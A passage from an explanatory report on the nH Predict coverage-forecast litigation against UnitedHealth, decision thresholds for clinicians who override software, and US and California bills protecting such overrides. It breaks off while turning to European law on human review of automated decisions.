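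In July 2019 naviHealth began managing this work for UnitedHealth, which bought naviHealth in May 2020. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with past patients. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), citing the health news outlet STAT, says the software compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function against a database of six million people. Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice-president, said in a sworn declaration filed with UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that the outputs include the estimated length of stay, the patient's likely functional gains, the amount of therapy, the help needed after discharge and the risk of a return to hospital.

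The forecast estimates a patient's stay from how long similar people stayed, but coverage depends on whether the patient still needs skilled care every day. Even a good forecast will be too short for some patients, because similar people recover at different speeds.

UnitedHealth says that about 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses and therapists, follow patients during their stays, and that about 122 physicians work as medical directors. It says these staff can depart from the forecast at three points.

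- The coordinator sets the date on which she will collect the patient's records and review the case. nH Predict helps to set this date, but the company says that the schedule is a matter for her clinical judgement.
- At the review, she can approve more days than the software forecast. She cannot deny coverage.
- If she can't establish that the care is still necessary, she refers the case to a medical director, who can approve more days or end coverage.

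A patient who loses coverage can appeal to an independent reviewer outside the company. Within the company, the only final decision a coordinator can make alone is to extend coverage, so a penalty for exceeding the forecast would punish her for making that decision.

A spokesperson for Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that runs naviHealth, told Becker's that qualified physicians, "not AI," decide what is medically necessary (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). But even if physicians make every denial, the forecast can affect when someone first asks whether coverage should end.

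Before May 2023, physicians may also have seen the forecast themselves, because staff ran an nH Predict report as part of referring a request for admission to a medical director. UnitedHealth Group argues that medical directors never relied on the tool to refuse admission, but the paragraph of Druga's declaration that its lawyers cite for this doesn't include that claim. The report could have anchored a physician who saw it, as a risk score can anchor a judge.

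### The alleged target

STAT's Casey Ross and Bob Herman published an investigation in March 2023 into how Medicare Advantage insurers used algorithms to end coverage for older patients. Their second investigation, published on 14 November 2023, was about pressure on UnitedHealth employees to follow nH Predict. The families of two patients who had died sued the company the same day.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* cites the November article for both central allegations, so the lawsuit and the reporting are not independent sources. The first allegation is that UnitedHealth set targets to keep stays in skilled nursing facilities within 1% of the forecast number of days. The second is that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the forecast, whether or not a patient needed more care. The plaintiffs later repeat the second allegation "upon information and belief,"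 which means they believe it but don't claim to know it first-hand.

The same applies to a lawsuit against Humana, another large insurer. In a *Class Action Complaint* (2023) filed in a Kentucky federal court that December, JoAnne Barrows and Susan Hagood make almost identical allegations and add that Humana worked with naviHealth to set the target. They support this by citing STAT's article about UnitedHealth and noting that Humana uses the same model, which is little evidence of how Humana treated its own staff.

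Barrows's account shows why a coordinator might want to depart from a forecast. She was 86 when she broke her leg, and had orders to put no weight on it for six weeks. She says Humana ended her coverage after about two weeks in a rehabilitation facility, against her doctor's recommendation, and that her appeals failed. Her account doesn't include nH Predict's forecast for her, or establish whether anyone at Humana wanted to cover a longer stay.

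UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the paragraphs alleging the target and the discipline, without elaborating. The company has also offered documents to show that it did not pay medical directors according to how many requests they approved or denied. The documents would not settle the matter, because the alleged target concerned the length of stays, and a company could hold coordinators to it without paying any physician for denials.

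| Claim | Who makes it | UnitedHealth's reply | Court finding so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff had a target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast | The plaintiffs, citing STAT | Denies it | None |
| The company disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from the forecast | The plaintiffs, citing STAT | Denies it | None |
| nH Predict in effect decides coverage | The plaintiffs | Denies it, and says that physicians make every denial | None |
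| Denials of post-acute care more than doubled after naviHealth arrived | Senate investigators | Says that their report also covers other tools | None, though a judge cited the figure when ordering documents |

In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the patients' lawyers cite an October 2024 Senate report as finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. But naviHealth began managing coverage when its software came into use, so the increase could have come from naviHealth's staff and procedures, from the forecast, or from pressure to follow the forecast. The figures also cover all post-acute care, while UnitedHealth says it used nH Predict only for skilled nursing facilities.

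### The "90% error rate"

The plaintiffs also claim that UnitedHealth knows that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They base this on appeals, saying that the company or federal administrative judges reverse over 90% of denials. That figure can only refer to appealed denials, because the plaintiffs also say that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials. If 0.2% of patients appeal and 90% of them win, reviewers overturn 180 denials and uphold 20. Nobody has reviewed the other 99,800, so the true share of wrongful denials could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the reversal rate would overstate the share of wrongful denials among the rest. But frail patients with equally strong cases may lack the energy or money to appeal, so the rest could still include many wrongful denials.

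The 0.2% figure comes from a study of plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, not Medicare Advantage plans. UnitedHealth Group says the 90% figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market, including other companies' plans.

To measure the model's error rate, researchers would have to compare its forecasts with the length of stay patients needed, including patients who never received a denial. Even the true share of wrongful denials would not give that rate, because it would leave out every patient whose coordinator approved more care and would count mistakes people made after seeing an accurate forecast. A reviewer may also reverse a denial because of medical records the insurer had not seen.

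This is difficult if an insurer acts on the forecasts. A patient forecast to stay 17 days may go home on day 17 because the insurer has stopped paying and she can't afford to stay. Her record then shows a 17-day stay, as the software predicted, even if she needed a longer one. If staff complied with a strict adherence target, the software would look more accurate. If the developer later added those stays to the database, new forecasts would partly reflect the old ones.

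### The Minnesota case

On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make decisions on claims, and the remaining issue is whether the company complied with those documents when it allegedly used artificial intelligence. In June 2025, Tunheim confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the documents. The court is therefore unlikely to decide whether nH Predict's forecasts were good or how much care each patient should have received.

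The alleged discipline matters to this narrower dispute. If a physician signed every denial, UnitedHealth can argue that it kept its promise. The *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* argues that the software's "recommendations" dictated coverage because the company did not permit employees to deviate from them. If the patients prove that, the court may have to decide whether someone who was not free to disagree really made the decision.

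On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). She rejected the company's argument that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny coverage. The documents must go back to November 2017, before UnitedHealth used nH Predict, so that the plaintiffs can look for changes in staff incentives after it was introduced. Elkins refused the plaintiffs' request for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees.

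She also ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its developers designed it to replace physicians' decisions, but not its source code. She wrote that whether the company uses it to decide coverage was an argument for later in the case. Her order covers what UnitedHealth must hand over, and she made no finding that the company punished anyone for departing from a forecast.

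The personnel files may not settle that either. Julie Karger, a UnitedHealth personnel director, declared under oath that the files do not include managers' notes and generally do not include informal reprimands. A dismissal may be coded only as "involuntary." A manager could therefore have warned a coordinator about long stays without any record of it in her file. A written target may be easier to find, since it would probably appear in performance criteria or training materials.

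In May, the District Court's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave UnitedHealth more time to produce the documents. Later that month, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for expert evidence and for asking to proceed as a class action.

The latest dispute was about the patients' financial loss. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) says one measure of it is what they overpaid for plans that did not include the promised review. UnitedHealth wanted to raise the "filed-rate" defence, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has accepted. According to the District Court's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September, Elkins allowed the company to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The court had not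 certified a class when UnitedHealth filed the new answer on 4 September.

### How a penalty changes the decision

The earlier calculation about Home Office paperwork also works for punishment. With *p* again as the operator's estimate of the probability that a recommendation is wrong, let *F* be the cost to her of following a wrong one, *W* the cost to her of a wrong override, and *D* a penalty for any departure, right or wrong, which is the kind of discipline that two American bills aim to prevent. Following the recommendation costs her *pF* on average, and overriding it costs her (1 − *p*)*W* + *D*. She overrides when:

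*pF* > (1 − *p*)*W* + *D*

Rearranging this gives the probability she needs to reach:

*p* > (*W* + *D*) / (*F* + *W*)

If each mistake is a loss of 1 for her and there is no penalty, the threshold is 50%. A penalty of 0.5 raises it to 75%. A penalty of 1 raises it to 100%, so she would not override even if she were certain. In general, she has no reason to override once *D* is at least as large as *F*, whatever *W* is.

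Employers can also discourage overrides without punishing correct ones. If *D* is zero but a wrong override hurts an employee four times as much as following a wrong recommendation, she needs to be more than 80% sure she is right before overriding is in her interest. Melissa Beebe described this kind of risk at her hospital.

To see how these thresholds affect decisions, suppose the operator receives 100 doubtful recommendations, and her estimates of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Suppose also that her estimates are accurate, so about 50 of the recommendations are wrong, and that overriding a wrong one always gives the right answer.

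| Costs to the operator | She overrides above | Overrides | Override precision | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = *W* = 1, *D* = 0 | 50% | 50 | 75% | 25 |
| *F* = *W* = 1, *D* = 0.5 | 75% | 25 | 87.5% | About 31 |
| *W* = 4*F*, *D* = 0 | 80% | 20 | 90% | 34 |
| *F* = *W* = 1, *D* = 1 | Never | 0 | None to measure | 50 |

As the threshold rises, a larger share of her remaining overrides are correct, because she gives up the least certain ones first. An employer who looked only at that share might conclude that the penalty had improved her judgement, even though the total number of errors had gone up.

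*F* is the operator's loss, which may be much smaller than the decision subject's. A patient who goes home too early may fall or pay thousands of dollars for further care, while the coordinator may suffer only a bad conscience or a complaint. The less she loses by following a bad forecast, the smaller the penalty needed to stop her from overriding it.

The penalty she expects also matters, and it depends on how likely she thinks it is as well as how severe. One colleague's dismissal could raise *D* for a whole team, even if the employer dismissed him for an unrelated reason. Staff could therefore feel bound by a forecast even at a company that never punished anyone for departing from it.

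A penalty can help if operators override too readily, as most of the bail judges seem to have done. Suppose an overconfident operator is 75% sure the recommendation is wrong in cases where it is wrong only half the time. A penalty of 0.5 would then stop the overrides that do more harm than good. But the employer would have to know how overconfident she was to set the right penalty, and few employers have the data for that. The calculation also takes *p* as given, but an operator who expects punishment for every override may stop looking for evidence that would raise it.

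### How a target removes discretion

If UnitedHealth applied the alleged 1% target to each patient, coordinators would have very little room for judgement. One per cent of a 17-day forecast is about four hours. The Humana plaintiffs say that patients are typically entitled to at most 100 days in a nursing home, and 1% of that is one day, so a coordinator who approved one extra day for a patient with a shorter forecast would miss the target.

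The complaint leaves open whether the target applied to each patient or to an average. If it applied to an average, whether a coordinator was penalized for extending one patient's stay would depend on how long her other patients stayed. Suppose she has 30 patients, each forecast to stay 17 days. The forecasts add up to 510 days, and 1% of that is about five days, so she can give one patient five extra days without missing the target. If a second patient needs five more days just as badly, approving them would put her over the limit unless other patients leave early.

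In both versions she can still press the button that approves more care. The company could truthfully say that coordinators use their own clinical judgement and that only physicians deny coverage. Someone who tested the software or read the coverage policy would not find the restriction, because it would be in the performance review. The documents on how UnitedHealth evaluated its coordinators are probably more informative about this part of the dispute than the source code that Elkins withheld.

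An insurer has legitimate reasons to question long stays. UnitedHealth's lawyers point out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and coordinators who approve care too freely waste money. But under a target based on the forecast, a long stay counts as a mistake even when the patient still needs daily skilled care. The insurer could instead have physicians check a random sample of stays against Medicare's criteria, including stays that ended on the forecast date.

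## Two American bills to protect clinicians who override

Two American bills, neither in force, would stop health-care employers from punishing clinicians who override software. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* in the U.S. Senate on 9 October 2025. The Senate referred it to its health committee, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. California's legislature passed the other bill, AB 2575, in August 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

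Both bills try to write the "no penalty" condition into law. Their drafters had to decide which overrides deserve protection, who may see the override record, and what an employer can still do about a clinician who gives bad care.

### Whom the federal bill would protect

The federal bill defines an override as a decision contrary to the software's output. The bill covers anyone who needs a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care, including school nurses and home health aides. It also covers people who decide for an insurer whether to pay for care, so it would apply to staff like the nH Predict coordinators.

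The bill applies to clinical decision support systems, meaning software that gives clinicians predictions, alerts or recommendations about a patient's care. Its definition covers algorithms that follow clinical guidelines as well as models that learn from data, so it would include a simple alert that goes off when a patient's temperature and pulse pass fixed limits.

The forbidden punishments include dismissal, suspension, demotion, discipline, lost pay, a missed promotion, a worse schedule, a bad review, the loss of a physician's right to admit patients, and any other action or inaction that leaves the clinician materially worse off. This breadth matters because an employer who dislikes a clinician's overrides can give her night shifts without opening a disciplinary case. The list also includes a "retaliatory investigation", so an employer can still open an investigation that isn't retaliatory.

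The bill would bar an employer from doing any of these things because a clinician overrode the software in line with the bill's rules. Those rules let clinicians override "in a timely manner" if they judge, at the time, that this is appropriate for the patient. They may also override when the law, including civil rights law, requires it.

The words "at the time" protect clinicians from being judged in hindsight. If a nurse had good reason to reject an alert at 2 a.m., a laboratory result at 8 a.m. does not remove her protection. But the test is the clinician's own judgement, and the bill does not require that judgement to be reasonable. An employer who suspected a nurse of rejecting alerts out of laziness would have to show that she did not believe the override was right for the patient.

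The bill does not define "timely." A rule that nurses need a physician's approval, like the one Melissa Beebe described, might comply if a physician answers within a minute but not if the answer takes an hour. A nurse who asks for approval and doesn't get it has not overridden anything, but another clause would protect her. It would ban retaliation against anyone who tries to use a right under the bill or asks the employer for help with a concern about the software.

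### Training and the committee

Employers would have to train clinicians in how to use the software, how and when to override it, how its developers built it, and where it may be biased or otherwise limited. The list does not include automation bias, so a hospital could meet the requirement without teaching it. A lesson on automation bias was the only one that helped the students in Skitka's training experiment.

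Each employer would also need a committee on the software, with at least as many non-managers as managers and a seat for any union that represents the clinicians. The committee would meet at least every three months, advise on policy and report its findings. The employer would have to review the committee's suggestions but could reject them, so nurses could report that an alert keeps going off for patients with leukaemia but could not require the employer to switch it off.

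### Who may see the override record

The bill calls the override record "override data". The employer's policy must forbid sharing such data about a specific clinician, or about a group whose members someone could reasonably identify. For example, a report that night-shift nurses rejected 40% of alerts would reveal little about any of them if 30 nurses shared those shifts, but it would mainly describe one nurse's decisions if she worked most of them.

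The bill restricts sharing but not collection, so a hospital could record every rejected alert with the nurse's name and the time, and keep the record for years. The bill also doesn't define "sharing". The quality department would plainly be sharing data if it sent a ward manager a list of who rejected what, but it is less clear whether letting the manager open the log herself counts. The manager still could not punish a nurse for what is in the log, but the nurse might never find out that the manager had read it.

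The sharing ban has two exceptions. The employer may tell patients or their representatives about a decision in the patient's care, and may share the data in a civil, criminal or administrative case about malpractice, negligence or a breach of law. The bill also lets employers review how well the software performs, so a hospital could still count how often its sepsis alert was wrong without using clinicians' names.

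### Penalties under the federal bill

The Department of Health and Human Services would enforce the rules on policy, training and data through the office that already handles medical privacy complaints. The Department of Labor would enforce the ban on punishment, with fines of up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations.

Clinicians could also sue their employer for up to three times their losses. A court could also award $5,000 to $20,000 for each forbidden punishment, and $10,000 to $100,000 for each act of retaliation against someone who complained or used a right under the bill. The court could reinstate a dismissed clinician during the case, and an arbitration clause in her contract would not prevent her from suing.

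This right to sue covers punishment and retaliation but not a leak of the override record. A nurse whose manager circulated her override history could use this right only if she could show that her employer had also acted against her. Otherwise, she would have to complain to the health department or hope that her state's attorney general would act.

### What AB 2575 would have done

Lawmakers amended AB 2575 nine times, so descriptions of it vary widely. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the final text, which is much shorter than the federal bill. It does not provide for a committee or training, or limit who may see the override record. Its central rule bars employers from retaliating or discriminating against a worker who provides direct patient care "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," a clinical decision support system. A worker could complain to the Labor Commissioner,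 the state official who enforces employment law, and the commissioner could investigate, order temporary relief, issue a citation or go to court.

The final text also covers less software. It applies only to artificial intelligence, which it defines as a system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. An employer might argue that an alert based on fixed limits for temperature and pulse does not infer anything, so is not covered.

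The bill lost some of its protections as it moved through the legislature. An April summary by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) describes a version that protected a worker's "request to override" as well as the override itself. The final text does not mention requests, so it is less clear that it would have helped a nurse in Beebe's position. The June version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), would also have let clinicians ask for a list of every such system used at their workplace, with a summary of each system's training data, known risks and performance. The final text omits this provision, which would have helped clinicians judge when to distrust a system.

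The word "solely" weakens the rule. Suppose a hospital dismisses a nurse for arriving late twice and overriding an alert, and would have kept her if she had not overridden the alert. She might lose her case because the override was not the only reason. She would have a better chance under the federal bill, which would have the Department of Labor use the burdens of proof from a law that protects aviation whistleblowers. She would need to show that the override contributed to her dismissal, and the hospital would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her without the override.

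### Why protecting reliance matters

AB 2575 would have protected clinicians who follow the software as well as those who override it. The federal bill's ban on punishment covers only overrides. Protecting overrides alone can lead clinicians to override too often, which is a reason to protect those who follow the software too.

The threshold from the nH Predict case, (*W* + *D*) / (*F* + *W*), shows why. *F* is the operator's loss from following a wrong recommendation, *W* is her loss from a wrong override, and *D* is the penalty for any override. Suppose *F* and *W* are each 2, of which 1 comes from her employer and 1 from elsewhere, such as a lawsuit or her conscience.

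| What the employer may punish | *F* | *W* | *D* | She overrides above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of mistake, and every override | 2 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| Both kinds of mistake | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Only mistakes made by following the software | 2 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Neither kind of mistake | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

In the third row, she rejects alerts that she thinks are almost twice as likely to be right as wrong, which would be dangerous with sepsis. Protecting both choices brings the threshold back to 50%.

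Protecting both also has a drawback. A clinician whose employer can punish neither mistake has less to lose by not checking at all, and the experiments on accountability suggest that people check more when they have to answer for accuracy. AB 2575 deals with this by keeping some mistakes punishable. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care (the level of care a competent professional would give), use their own judgement, stay within the work their licence allows, and follow the employer's written policies.

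Under the bill, the last of these duties does not extend to any policy that makes workers accept the software's output, defer to it or refrain from overriding it. Without this exclusion, a hospital could remove the whole protection by writing a policy that nurses must obey the alert.

### The nurses' case and the hospitals' objections

The California Nurses Association and the California Labor Federation sponsored AB 2575, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). They argued that a nurse can't protect a patient from a bad recommendation if she may lose her job for trying. National Nurses United also presented the bill as a way to stop developers and hospitals from escaping responsibility for harm.

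The California Medical Association, which represents physicians, opposed the bill, as did the California Hospital Association and the Chamber of Commerce, according to an April analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The coalition's letter, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), makes two main objections to the override rule. It claims that health-care workers would have "unrestrained authority" to override without review or supervision, and could decide subjectively whether to use data that might save a life. It also claims that hospitals would face liability for responding to a clinician's mistake with discipline or with peer review, in which colleagues examine the care she gave.

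The letter is dated 18 August, before the last three sets of amendments. It objects at length to disclosure requirements that are not in the final text, so it is not a reliable guide to the bill that reached the governor. But the hospitals did not drop the second objection. After the veto, the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* described AB 2575 as a ban on adverse action against a worker who overrides the software "even when a patient is harmed."

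The bill got 18 votes in favour and 10 against in the Senate on 28 August, three short of the 21 it needed, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026). The Senate agreed the same day to vote again, amended the bill and passed it on 31 August. The Assembly accepted the changes by 51 votes to 16.

### A nurse who misses a case of sepsis

In a hypothetical case, an alert warns at 2 a.m. that a man recovering from a hip operation may have sepsis. The nurse thinks the operation caused his fever and fast pulse, so she rejects the alert and does not call a physician. By 8 a.m. he is in septic shock, and he spends three weeks in intensive care. The hospital investigates what went wrong and considers whether to discipline her.

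AB 2575 would not have limited what the hospital could look at. The hospital could still have read the patient's chart, checked when the nurse last took his temperature, asked her what she was thinking and examined the alert's log.

The federal bill would make the review harder. The hospital could read most of the chart, but the entry showing that the nurse rejected the alert is override data, and the two exceptions to the sharing ban do not mention peer review. On a literal reading, the hospital could tell the man's family that she rejected an alert, and the family's lawyers could use the log in court, but a quality officer could not give the log to the colleagues reviewing her care. The panel could still ask her about the alert. The drafters probably did not want a jury to have better evidence than the panel. They could add an exception for reviews of serious harm, though a hospital might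 then open a review whenever it wanted to see someone's record.

Whether the hospital could discipline the nurse depends on what she did before and after rejecting the alert. The table gives the most natural reading of each bill, but no court has tested these readings. In the last row, the nurse instead trusts a false alarm.

| What the nurse did | Federal bill | AB 2575 |
|---|---|---|
| Examined the man, judged the alert wrong and wrote down why | No discipline for the override | No discipline based solely on the override, but the hospital may argue that her care was below standard |
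| Rejected the alert without looking at him | Discipline possible for failing to examine him | Discipline possible for failing to examine him or use her own judgement |
| Examined him, then skipped the hourly checks that hospital policy required | Discipline possible for the missed checks | Discipline possible for the missed checks |
| Broke a hospital rule against rejecting sepsis alerts | No discipline | No discipline based solely on the override, because the rule does not count as a duty |
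| Gave a dialysis patient too much fluid because of a false alert | No protection | No discipline based solely on relying on the alert, but the hospital may argue that her care was below standard |

In the second and third rows, the hospital can identify something the nurse did wrong apart from the override. It can discipline her for that under either bill, so the claim that hospitals would have "no ability" to address harm is overstated.

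The first row is harder because the bad care and the override are the same act. The nurse examined the man, had all the facts she needed and drew the wrong conclusion. Under the federal bill, the hospital probably could not discipline her even if every competent nurse would have called a physician. The hospitals' objection is strongest here, although a licensing board could still act against her and the patient could still sue. AB 2575 leaves the hospital more room to discipline her, because it could say it was acting on a breach of the standard of care that happened to take the form of an override.

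A hospital that simply wanted to punish overrides could make the same argument. One way to test it is to ask what the hospital would have done on a ward without the software. If a nurse there saw the same fever and pulse, did nothing, and received only a talk with a supervisor, then dismissing the nurse who rejected the alert looks like punishment for the override. If the hospital would have dismissed both nurses, the alert made no difference to its decision. The test needs comparable cases, which a small clinic may not have.

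A hospital that looks only at patients who came to harm will also misjudge how often overrides are correct. Suppose a ward receives 1,000 sepsis alerts in a year, of which 100 are real. The nurses reject 800 of the 900 false alerts and, by mistake, five of the real ones. More than 99% of their overrides are correct, but the reviews that follow harm to a patient concern only the other five. A nurse who expects to be dismissed after such a review has a strong reason to stop rejecting alerts, and the ward would go back to treating hundreds of people for a condition they don't have.

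The objection about supervision is partly right. AB 2575 does not prevent a hospital from having a physician look at every patient whose alert a nurse has rejected. But a rule that the nurse must wait for the physician's approval in effect forbids her to override until then, so the hospital probably could not have disciplined her for breaking it. Losing the power to enforce advance approval might matter little for a blood test but a great deal for a decision that can't be reversed an hour later. However, approval rules do not always stop good overrides, as the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County showed.

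### The veto

According to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered the "solely" standard impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. He also praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to the subject.

The final text tries to address the second concern. The commissioner would only have to decide why the employer acted, as labour officials do in other retaliation cases. She would not have to decide whether the worker met the standard of care, and her ruling would not settle a malpractice or licensing case.

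This works when the employer's stated reason is a missed check or a late arrival. It works less well in the first row of the table. If the hospital claims it dismissed the nurse for bad care, the commissioner has to decide whether the hospital believed that, and the claim is more believable when the care was bad. She could look at how the hospital treated similar mistakes, but she would need someone with clinical knowledge to tell her which mistakes were similar. The governor's concern was therefore valid, though a panel of independent clinicians advising the commissioner might have addressed it without a veto.

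The criticism of "solely" can be used to argue against the bill or for a stronger one. Employers usually have more than one reason for dismissing someone, so an official could seldom say that the override was the only one. Lawmakers could respond with a test that is easier for workers to meet, such as "contributed to" in the federal bill, but the hospitals would presumably oppose that even more strongly.

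An earlier California attempt, the Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 858* (2022), on workers' rights and health information technology, would have added a new article at the same place in the Labor Code as AB 2575, but the governor vetoed it in September 2022. Unions had more success with other AI bills in 2026. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that the governor signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had pushed for, including limits on using AI to fire people. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the Labor Federation, told Johnson there was still work to do on AI in health care.

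### Malpractice claims

Neither bill would protect a clinician from a patient's lawsuit. The federal bill expressly leaves malpractice and negligence claims over an override unchanged, and it lets lawyers use the override record in those cases. The log would damage the defence of the nurse in the example because it proves that she received a warning and rejected it at a particular minute. But a record can also help a clinician: if Adam Hart's patient had died and her family had sued, a note about the dialysis catheter would have been his best defence.

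This limits what any ban on discipline can do. In the threshold calculation, part of *W* comes from the risk of a lawsuit, and a clinician who fears a jury more than her manager will still hesitate to override. The same fear can also encourage her to override, because following a wrong recommendation may lead to a claim too.

The other half of AB 2575 dealt with claims of that second kind. Suppose the software wrongly clears a patient, the nurse accepts its output, and the patient sues the hospital and the developer. The hospital and the developer might argue that the nurse's failure to override was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event that breaks the link between their conduct and the harm. If the argument succeeds, they owe nothing. AB 2575 would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system from using this defence.

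They could still have argued that the nurse was partly to blame. Suppose a jury put 50% of the responsibility on the developer, 30% on the hospital and 20% on the nurse. A successful superseding-cause defence would reduce the developer's share from 50% to zero. Under AB 2575, the developer could have used the nurse's conduct only to argue for a smaller share. It could also have shown that it took precautions, such as giving the hospital clear warnings about the system's limits. The bar did not apply to malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians.

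The two halves of the bill belong together. Without them, a hospital can discourage nurses from overriding and then, when a patient is harmed, argue that a nurse should have overridden, which would make the nurse a moral crumple zone. California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, which gives them more reason to blame the person who used it.

It is hard to say how often the bar would have changed a result. A superseding cause generally has to be something the defendant could not have been expected to foresee, and a tired nurse who accepts a recommendation is easy to foresee, so many such defences might fail even without the bar. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), the governor's message does not discuss this half of the bill, so his reasons for rejecting it are unknown.

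### What AB 1979 protects

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed AB 1979, another bill sponsored by the California Nurses Association. From 1 January 2027, hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices must take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed clinician's ability to use independent professional judgement when a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), these facilities also may not let AI independently do clinical work that requires a licence, or use it to direct unlicensed staff in doing that work.

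The law places a duty on the institution but gives the clinician no remedy. If a hospital dismisses a nurse for overriding an alert, she cannot use AB 1979 to complain to the Labor Commissioner or claim lost wages. She could argue that a hospital which punishes overrides has not taken reasonable steps to preserve her judgement, which seems a fair reading of the text. But the licensing boards enforce the law, and they can only discipline a physician who breaks it or seek a court order when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. Neither power easily covers a hospital that gives a nurse a bad performance review for an override.

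AB 1979 may still help before anything goes wrong, because a hospital's lawyers would now have a reason to object to a protocol that orders nurses to obey an alert, or to a system that orders tests without a clinician's decision. Of the five conditions for real control, the law does most for authority, but it does little for a nurse who already has authority and is afraid to use it.

The bill's opponents were also easier to satisfy. An early draft would have banned the use of AI to replace the judgement of licensed professionals. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed instead that no clinical decision should rest solely on the output of such a system, and the final wording was "reasonable steps". According to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, relaying Mercury News reporting, the hospital and medical associations ended up neutral. A hospital association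 spokesman endorsed the principle that clinicians should have the final say over care. The same association had opposed AB 2575, which would have let a nurse bring a complaint when a hospital did not follow that principle.

It is not yet clear what hospitals will have to change. When the Mercury News asked for an example of a current use of AI that the new law would forbid, neither the bill's author nor the nurses' union offered one. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reported that nurses had picketed Kaiser Permanente's hospitals over AI shortly before the bill reached the governor. Kaiser maintains that its clinicians, not its software, make decisions about care.

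## European and Californian law on the person who reviews an automated decision

The two American health bills aim to protect the operator, while European law starts with the person affected by the decision, who has a right not to have software alone make certain decisions about them. An employer could try to satisfy that right by having someone click "confirm", so judges and legislators have had to work out what a reviewer must do. The EU's directive on platform work goes furthest, because it also limits what a company may do to a reviewer who disagrees with the software.

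| Law | When a person has to be involved | When it applies | Protection for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In decisions with serious effects, with some exceptions | Since 2018 | None |
| Platform Work Directive | In suspensions and terminations, and in regular checks on the software | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 | No dismissal, discipline or other bad treatment for doing the job |
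| AI Act | While a high-risk system is in use | From December 2027 | Only for reporting a breach of the Act |
| California's SB 947 | When an employer relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss | From 1 July 2027 | No specific protection reported |

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22, which the EU's Court of Justice sets out in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side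 and contest the decision.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement were enough to avoid it, a company could pay someone to approve whatever the software proposed. European data protection authorities therefore say in their guidelines that the involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time").

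### Uber's two reviewers

Four Uber drivers went to court in Amsterdam after the company accused them of fraud and closed their accounts. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two employees on Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to examine other facts as well as the software's output. De Clercq, another law firm, adds that both employees had to agree before Uber could deactivate an account.

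The Amsterdam District Court accepted in 2021 that this was "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers.

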